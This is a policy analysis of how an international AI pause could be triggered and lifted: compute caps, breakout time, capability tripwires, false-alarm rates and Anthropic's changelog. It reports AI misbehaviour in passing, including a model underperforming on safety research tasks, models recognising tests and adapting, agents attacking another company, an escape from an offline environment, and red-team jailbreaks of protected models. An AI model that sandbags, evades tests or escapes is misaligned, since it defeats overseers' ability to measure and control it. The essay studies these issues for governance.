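The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A company that wants the ban lifted could call the 62 percent who gave lower figures a consensus, while its opponents could cite the 38 percent as proof that none exists.

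Pollsters can measure public buy-in, but the result depends on what they ask and where. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's polling found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. Before the ban could be lifted, pollsters would have to ask a different question, and the statement doesn't specify which countries they would have to poll.

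A technical finding could be more definite. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes several candidates. The most demanding is a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements. Researchers would extract the algorithms from a neural network's weights and prove that those algorithms obey a written specification. Many developers consider this intractable.

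Testing by attackers is more practical. In one experiment that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers from a protected model, and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had lifted a treaty's limits based on the first result, they would have relied on protections that soon failed in public testing.

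### The MIRI draft treaty

Under a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a treaty body would decide when to lift the limits. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

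The treaty text sets no end date and no conditions for lifting the limits. The accompanying paper suggests conditions including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. It says the details remain open to debate.

An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, can raise a limit or amend the treaty only by consensus, so either government can keep the pause in force by refusing. If the two agree, they can end it over the objections of every other treaty member. The head of the treaty's technical body can change a limit immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

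A country may withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may still sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort.

### Why the limits count computing power

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a moratorium based on computing power, or compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, explain that compute is attractive as a basis for regulation because it is an objective quantity and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists. Evaluations require an existing model and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

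Outsiders can also estimate compute from physical evidence. A training run's total compute is roughly the number of chips times their working speed times how long they run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the reporting rule easily but would take much longer to break the ban. Large clusters are hard to hide because of their size, heat and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100.

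A compute cap used as a trigger stops large training runs that would have been harmless, such as one for a medical model, unless the treaty body grants an exception. It also misses dangerous models that need little compute, and these become more common as algorithms improve.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a cap stays fixed, the largest permitted training run could after one year match a run that needed three times as much compute when the cap was set, and after two years one that needed nine times as much. The table shows how far the cap would have to fall to keep its original effect.

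| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute of the largest permitted run | Cap that would keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 4 | 81 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

The MIRI draft allows training runs of 10^22 FLOP without approval and prohibits runs of 10^24 FLOP. After a little over four years, the smaller run could produce a model as capable as the larger one produces today. A fixed cap therefore gradually stops limiting capabilities, even if no one decides to end the pause.

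Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. The threefold figure comes from a period when researchers could experiment freely, so a ban should slow the trend. Nobody knows by how much. Enforcing the ban would mean interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

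Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the cap, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. Capability tests would therefore help set the trigger but would not serve as the trigger themselves. A model that hides its abilities could still delay the adjustment.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what an agreement permits to a capability it forbids. Negotiators used this idea in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Some advocates of an AI pause would set its limits the same way, by estimating how long other governments need to detect and stop a violation, then choosing limits that make a breakout take longer than that.

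Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden capability requires a training run of 10^27 FLOP and that governments need a year to detect and stop a violation. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in practice, so a country that seized 100,000 of them could finish the run in about four months, well before other governments could stop it. To make the run take at least a year, the agreement would have to limit each country to about 32,000 chips. If the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, the limit would have to drop to about 10,600 chips after one year and 3,500 after two.

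This calculation leaves out the time needed to gather staff and recover from failed attempts. It also assumes the violator starts from nothing. A violator that already has a capable model could train it further and use it to write code and run experiments. Negotiators could compensate by allowing fewer chips or by banning use of the most capable models.

The MIRI draft adopts neither choice in full. It lets countries keep their chips, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge may leave too little time to stop a violator. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but the useful work those chips do would be lost. The draft does let the council limit annual chip production. It also lets companies keep running their existing models, though Scher and colleagues warn that a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe in use would require more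 invasive controls. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, which makes it harder to assume that no such model exists.

Governments can use breakout time to justify relaxing a limit as well as tightening it. If better monitoring cut the time for detection and response from a year to three months, the agreement in the example could allow four times as many chips with the same margin. But the calculation depends on an estimate of how much compute the forbidden capability needs, which nobody can measure in advance. Governments also can't use the calculation to determine when the capability itself has become safe to develop.

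### How earlier treaties ended

Finke surveyed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, looking for a model. They mostly set a duration and explain how a member may leave. None of them defines success and then ends when its members achieve it.

| Agreement | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until two years after any member gives notice | Japan gave notice |
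| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, later indefinite | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but members have accused each other of violations |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987), on the ozone layer | No end date, with withdrawal possible after four years | Nobody has withdrawn |
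| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Later treaties replaced it, and the last of them has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date, with withdrawal possible after three years | The United States has given notice twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

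Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members of a treaty with no exit clause can end it at any time if they all consent. One member usually can't leave alone unless the treaty implies such a right or circumstances have changed fundamentally.

### Finke's criteria and grades

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to a compute cap and raise it in steps. He calls the condition for each step a relaxation condition and judges candidates by four criteria. The condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. It should be verifiable, so that there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving governments a plausible way out if they change their minds, since otherwise they may refuse to sign or may cheat. Finally, it should have precedent,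 meaning that it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
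| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, so both expert consensus and technical findings belong in that row.

One researcher assigned these grades by judgement, without a scoring rule or a second grader. The precedent for having no relaxation condition is graded low in the text but medium in the table. The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents is generous, since Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. An absence of incidents is also a doubtful measure of safety, because a period without incidents under a cap is poor evidence of what would happen without the cap.

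The ranking depends heavily on how much each criterion counts. Score high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. With equal weights, a fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, just ahead of progress in preparedness with 8. But Finke considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If those criteria get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, preparedness leads with 23 points and the time limit falls to 19. (Finke gives only the order of importance and doesn't add up the grades.)

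Finke's recommendation combines several candidates. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems acting against human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention on ozone, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. His proposal reverses that order by imposing limits at once and deciding later how to end them.

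A member could also withdraw with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. The MIRI draft instead requires 12 months' notice, to prevent a departing country from joining the race. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

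### A pause without end, or an easy way out

Some conditions for lifting a pause may be impossible to meet. Scientists may never agree that a system is safe if nobody has been allowed to build it, and a mathematical proof of safety may be unattainable. People who want the pause to continue can also obstruct conditions that are achievable. Finke warns that someone could deliberately cause incidents to keep the limits in place. If lifting the pause required a global project that included a particular country, that country could prolong the pause by not joining.

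Vague or weak tests could allow limits to be lifted too early, because companies with billions of dollars at stake will try to satisfy the wording whether or not the risk has fallen. If a panel must declare a consensus, a government could appoint experts who favor lifting the limits. A fixed end date is no safer, since developers can prepare larger training runs in advance and lobby against renewal as the date approaches.

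Ending a pause too early looks worse than ending it too late, because governments can still lift a limit that has lasted too long but can't undo a catastrophe. This would favour the strictest possible test for lifting limits if governments were certain to honour it. But governments have left earlier treaties or let them expire when they no longer wanted them, which suggests that they might not honour this test either. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against that of abandoning the agreement. If the test were impossible to meet, governments could therefore end the pause early and in a disorderly way, which the test was meant to prevent.

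The outcome may depend more on what happens when governments disagree about the test for lifting the limits than on the test itself. Under the MIRI draft, disagreement keeps the limits in place, so a country that benefits from the pause can prolong it. Read literally, Finke's plan lets the agreement lapse unless members agree to extend it, so a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension.

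Finke's plan would be safer if the cap stayed in force until the members agreed on conditions for lifting it, with withdrawal open to any government that lost patience, but fewer governments might sign up. Raising the cap in small steps, as Finke envisages, would make these terms easier to accept, because no single decision would remove the whole limit. If a step turned out to be a mistake, the members could refuse the next one, but that would work only if they had also lowered the cap to offset better algorithms.

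## Early and late warning signals as triggers

A pause can be triggered by a leading indicator, which appears before the danger it warns of, or by a lagging indicator, which appears only once something has gone wrong. The MIRI draft treaty uses a leading indicator. It would stop a training run because of its size, before anyone knew what the model could do. OpenAI acted on a lagging indicator in July 2026, when it stopped much of its work because its agents had attacked another company. A developer can't easily deny an attack, but by then the harm is done. Acting on a leading indicator may prevent the harm, but it relies on a forecast that anyone who wants to carry on can dispute.

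### From computing power to real incidents

A pause rule could use any of seven signals as its trigger. The table lists them roughly from earliest to latest.

| Signal | When it appears | How hard it is to dispute | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The amount is hard to dispute, but its link to danger isn't | Get more ability from the same compute |
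| Forecasts from smaller models | Before or early in training | Easy to dispute | Choose assumptions that postpone the danger |
| Capability evaluations | During and after training | Moderately hard | Test weakly, or test a convenient checkpoint |
| Measured speed-up of AI research | After months of faster progress | Easy to dispute, especially the cause | Choose a flattering baseline |
| Safeguards failing in tests | Before release | Hard, if the attack can be repeated | Use weak attackers |
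| Near misses | In training or use, before serious harm | The facts are hard to dispute, but not what might have followed | Keep fewer logs |
| Real incidents | After the harm | Very hard | Delay the investigation, or blame a user |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a metric that correlates with risk and that outsiders can verify, but not as sufficient on its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. The European Union's AI Act uses compute this way, classifying general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk and placing stricter duties on their providers.

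Forecasts have so far informed companies without binding them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required an internal forecast of a model's abilities before each training run, but called these forecasts "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity in pre-training had improved, and proposed that developers use this measure to pace their work. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity early, but it doesn't capture what a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

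Some companies look for early signs while a model is in training. One framework graded by Stelling and colleagues includes a "leading indicator assessment" during and after pre-training, and before deployment. It allows for a pause if the model shows signs of significant improvement. Stelling and colleagues wanted the framework to tie its promise to pause to clear thresholds, so that the decision would be unambiguous.

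The speed of AI research is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If combined gains in compute and algorithms would normally be 9-fold in a year, a doubled rate would make them 81-fold. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with, among other things, the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, so it has to decide which generations qualify. It also says it wouldn't count a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other factors held the overall rate constant. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

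Failed tests can delay a model's release before it harms anyone. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Near misses give more realistic evidence. The escape at OpenAI in September did little harm, but it showed that the offline environment had a security flaw. A company can still argue that nothing worse would have happened, and it can reduce its count of near misses by looking for them less carefully. The victim of a real attack, by contrast, can report it even if the developer doesn't.

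Risk would be a better trigger than any of these signals if anyone could measure it. In American aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are far less reliable than those in aviation, and a company that must stop when its estimate is too high has an incentive to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

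### Five criteria for a tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has proposed criteria for choosing capability thresholds, which he calls tripwires. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, looks for abilities that meet five conditions:

1. The ability is connected to a plausible way for a model to harm society.
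2. Reducing the risk to a low level could be difficult. If protection is quick and cheap, the developer can simply add it.
3. Without protection, the damage could be very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
4. The description of the ability can guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.
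5. The ability might emerge relatively soon.

For biological weapons, a limit eval might test whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. This would be slow and expensive, so evaluators would normally use cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails those would probably fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test could then show that it is harmless. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act accordingly.

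His criteria identify dangers that justify an expensive response, but they don't require that an outsider be able to check the result. He explicitly leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability aside. (He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

A list of tripwires also depends on predicting which dangers will matter. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some other risks. Less than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after their own models broke into other people's systems. His cyber tripwires concern how much a model would help a state's hackers or speed up the discovery of software flaws. A model could stay below both thresholds and still attack someone else's computer during a test, so a pause rule also needs triggers based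 on incidents.

### A sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy set its warning threshold below the point of danger, as reactor engineers do with a setpoint. Anthropic measured the margin in effective compute, roughly the compute that a model would have required without any improvements in training techniques. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the warning would come at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous, and committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

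Suppose the alarm level is 1 unit of effective compute, the danger begins at 6, and testers examine a model each time its effective compute grows fourfold. In the worst case, they test it at 0.99 units, just below the alarm level. By the next test it has reached 3.96 units and sets off the alarm, and its effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (6/3.96) before the danger begins. In general, the worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the interval between tests, here 6/4.

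The policy let training continue during testing, so this factor of 1.5 had to cover any growth in effective compute before the testers reported. If effective compute quadruples every four months at a steady rate, the testers have about five weeks before it grows by a factor of 1.5.

The margin also has to cover errors in the buffer. If the alarm actually goes off at one-third of the dangerous level instead of one-sixth, a model could be a third past that level before anyone tests it. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the policy required Anthropic to lock down access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

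Better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a large training run, so the policy also required tests every three months.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. In its place, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently instead of testing well.

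Anthropic had already struggled to follow the old rule. In a review of the rule's first year, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk at the time, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

These are good reasons to distrust the number six, but they don't show that having no number is better. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It could identify this small breach because the policy specified an interval. An outsider couldn't check "sufficiently far" in the same way.

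*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October changes, accepted six months between tests for the time being but warned that this would be too long once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing the final version of every model before release would be safer, but it would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests. A rule could instead shorten the interval as scores approach the trigger.

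Another option is to express the margin as a probability. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, tentatively suggests setting one threshold 100 times lower than the next. If the higher one corresponded to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year before safeguards, the lower one would correspond to 1 in a million. This defines caution clearly, but it relies on risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues consider highly unreliable.

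### Why half the alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate evaluation produces many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose an evaluation detects 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 95 percent of safe ones, and 5 percent of the models it tests are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, it catches 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. It also flags 5 percent of the 950 safe models, or about 48. Only 45 of the about 93 alarms are genuine, slightly under half.

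The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If half of all models were dangerous, 95 percent of the same evaluation's alarms would be correct. If only one in a thousand were, about 2 percent would be. An evaluation whose alarms were mostly false for early models may therefore deserve much more trust later, if dangerous models become more common.

An alarm that is wrong about half the time can still justify a pause. When it sounds, the probability of danger rises to 49 percent, far above the 1 percent at which the cautious developer in the earlier examples should pause.

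A quick early signal can reduce false alarms. Suppose the developer first uses a screen that flags 98 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. The screen only determines which models get the full evaluation, since it would be a poor trigger for a pause by itself. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 49 dangerous ones and 285 safe ones. The full evaluation of these 334 then triggers a pause for 44 dangerous models and 14 safe ones.

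With this sequence, 76 percent of the pauses are justified instead of 49 percent, and the developer needs only a third as many full evaluations but misses about one more dangerous model. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar sequence, in which evaluators might start with a multiple-choice test and run a more thorough one only if the model did well.

The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is wrong if a model hides its ability from both. A model that passes the screen also never reaches the full evaluation. The developer should therefore also fully evaluate a random sample of the models that pass the screen.

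A model that fails the screen but passes the full evaluation still has a 1.8 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer with the 1 percent threshold therefore has reason to test it again before clearing it. If the model also passes on fresh tasks, and the errors are independent of those in the earlier tests, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

### What weakens the tests in 2026

The 90 percent detection rate in this example is generous for current models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

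It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but a perfect score, like Astra's on the public test of writing exploits, shows only the minimum level of the model's ability. A rule triggered by a particular test therefore needs a replacement test ready before models reach the top score.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest.

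The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Conversations generated by Claude models looked more like real use to other companies' models as well, and this effect was large enough to change the ranking of models. But other evidence also suggests that models can recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the model's stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 percent across training. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

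A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it expects no real consequences. For a capability trigger, the main danger is that the model deliberately underperforms. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A low score on research tasks is not reassuring if the model is holding back.

Testers can also fail to elicit what a model can do. Anthropic's first-year review found that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the resulting risk was low. In the invented cyber test, however, changing only the number of attempts could change whether the model triggered a pause.

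If weak elicitation cut the detection rate in the earlier example from 90 to 60 percent, the evaluation would clear 20 of the 50 dangerous models instead of 5. The chance that a cleared model was dangerous would rise from about 0.6 percent to 2.2 percent, above the cautious developer's limit. The false-alarm rate would stay the same, so a company watching only for false alarms wouldn't notice the drop in detection.

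Tests of safeguards have a related weakness. In a November 13 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then comply after a user gradually changes the context.

### When a developer can't rule it out

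When tests are weak, a developer can reverse the burden of proof and treat a threshold as crossed unless it can show that the model lacks the ability. An inconclusive test then counts as an alarm. Bengio and colleagues report a similar approach in 2025, when several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI applied the same standard to Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026.

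Reversing the burden removes much of the reward for weak testing. A developer that runs a poor test and finds nothing may continue under an ordinary trigger, but under a "cannot rule out" standard it must stop until it has a better test. The standard also makes some disputes easier to settle. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, doesn't rule out a doubling, so the standard would treat that part of Anthropic's threshold as met.

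Pausing on an early warning causes more false alarms. In the earlier example, the quick screen couldn't clear 334 models, of which 49 were dangerous. Pausing all of them would catch about 5 more dangerous models than screening followed by a full evaluation. It would also pause about 271 more safe ones, and only 15 percent of the pauses would be justified. This is worthwhile if a missed stop is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm, so it makes sense for a developer that puts the ratio at 99 but not for one that puts it at 20.

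Anthropic's growing difficulty in ruling out its threshold for automated research suggests that, as models improve, the standard may be met almost every time. If tests could clear only one safe model in five, the developer in the example would pause 760 of the 950 safe models. The trigger would then no longer distinguish between models and would amount to a general ban on development without the required safeguards. Some people would welcome such a ban, but a company that adopts one should say so openly instead of presenting it as the result of a test.

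A warning signal can trigger a milder response than a full pause. In 2025, the companies that couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons added safeguards and released the models anyway. Each false alarm was therefore much less disruptive than a halt to training would have been, so a company can tolerate many more of them. If a model might escape or sabotage its developer's work, adding safeguards at release would be too late, so the developer should stop the training run when a test is inconclusive.

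"Rule out" also needs a definition, because otherwise the developer could declare any ability ruled out. Drawing on Karnofsky's limit evals, the rule could name several skills that the dangerous task requires, and count the ability as ruled out only if the model clearly fails at one of them after a fixed amount of fine-tuning and a fixed number of attempts. The fine-tuning matters because a model might fail on purpose. An outside evaluator could repeat the procedure, and would need to check for deliberate failure as well as low scores.

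Anthropic's 2023 policy placed a similar burden on the company after an alarm. If safeguards for the next level weren't ready, it had to pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. Anthropic made that judgment itself, and if it found the test too cautious, it had to build new tests and update the policy before resuming training.

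## Changing a pause rule after it has been written

A developer that may update its policy during a pause can end the pause by rewriting the rule. If it can do this whenever the rule becomes burdensome, the rule is only a statement of its current intentions. But mistakes in a rule that nobody can change can't be fixed, and early pause rules were bound to contain some. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to updating it regularly. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

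A developer can change a pause rule by amending its text or by reinterpreting the existing text. Suppose a rule requires a pause in training when a model takes over at least 8 of 40 networks. The board could raise the threshold to 12, or the staff could keep it at 8 but decide that a model has "taken over" a network only when it controls every machine on it. Either change might allow a training run to continue even though its model scored 9. Outsiders can find an amendment by comparing the old and new versions of the rule, but they may never hear of a reinterpretation.

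### Six changes in Anthropic's log

The changelog appended to Anthropic's policy covers almost three years of amendments. Under the current procedure, which is the same as in version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The log doesn't record who approved any particular change, whether a director objected or what the Trust advised.

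The table covers six changes that affect when Anthropic must test a model or strengthen its safeguards. The last column compares the old and new wording, and Anthropic may not agree with the comparison.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only further tests | At the level first considered, the ability doesn't call for those safeguards | Loosened |
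| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Teams were testing often instead of testing well | Loosened |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests by the time a model reaches the current level | Dangerous abilities don't come grouped in levels | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer covers theft by insiders with access to systems that process model weights | Such theft adds little to the risks that Level 3 addresses | Loosened |
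| April 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research | Readers found the old one ambiguous | Mostly clarified |
| July 2026 | The same threshold requires faster progress | It should detect runaway acceleration | Loosened |

Other entries tightened the policy. The October 2024 version added a threshold for automated AI research, and the March 2025 version added one for models that help state weapons programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A company that adds one threshold while removing another may be improving its policy overall, so each change needs its own assessment.

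The log gives the least detail about the largest change, the removal of the promise to pause in version 3.0. The entry for that version is two sentences and a link to an explanation. Anthropic's page of updates has marked-up copies showing every change in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

### Three days late, three months longer

Anthropic lengthened the testing interval by about 90 days, partly because it had finished one round of tests three days late, according to its first-year review. It said the delay had produced better tests. A grace period of a week or two would have covered the overrun, though Anthropic's broader complaint about the quality of rushed tests could still justify a longer interval.

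Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls in that review, and its remedy for three of them included changing the policy. It concluded that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. A company in this position should probably pursue both. But if it reports a breach and relaxes the rule in the same announcement, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was unreasonable or the company just found it inconvenient.

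Anthropic had a better justification for changing the autonomous replication trigger. It says it adopted the trigger provisionally, while it was working out which threats mattered, and then decided that models could reach this level of capability without needing Level 3 safeguards. This may be right, but the log gives only the conclusion, and an outsider would need the analysis behind it to judge whether the original trigger was likely to cause a false alarm.

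In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for Level 4 by the time it developed its first Level 3 model. The promise would soon have applied, because Anthropic's first release under Level 3, Claude Opus 4, came in May. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but the company can do so and still leave them unchanged. Before relying on Level 3 safeguards, it still had to show that the model was well short of any threshold for which they would be insufficient.

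### The insiders of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard on May 14, 2025. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also excluded anyone inside the company who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. Eight days later, the company announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the standard was in force.

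Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. For automated research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require a theft.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A criminal who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access, so weak protection against insiders can also help outsiders, whom the standard still covers. The footnote doesn't specify how many employees it excludes. It may be only the handful who had such access, or most engineers if they could request it.

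Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have met the old standard on the day it released Claude Opus 4. If it would have, an auditor's statement confirming this would have removed the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rule in order to pass.

### One threshold in three versions

The threshold for automated AI research matters most for pauses, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay mainly concern models that have crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

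Readers asked whether the threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the overall rate. It also replaced the historical baseline with an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without significant help from AI, and added full replacement of its researchers as a separate way to cross the threshold. Anthropic wrote on its update page that the revision didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the changelog. Whether the new baseline made the threshold easier or harder to reach depends on Anthropic's own estimate.

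The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the estimated rate without AI's help and the rate in the best extended period before AI contributed significantly. In an invented example, a capability index would rise by 10 points a year without AI's help, and it rose by 13 points a year in its best earlier period. The April version requires a rise of 20 points a year, and the July version requires 26. If automation raises the rate to 23 points a year, the company has crossed the April threshold but not the July one.

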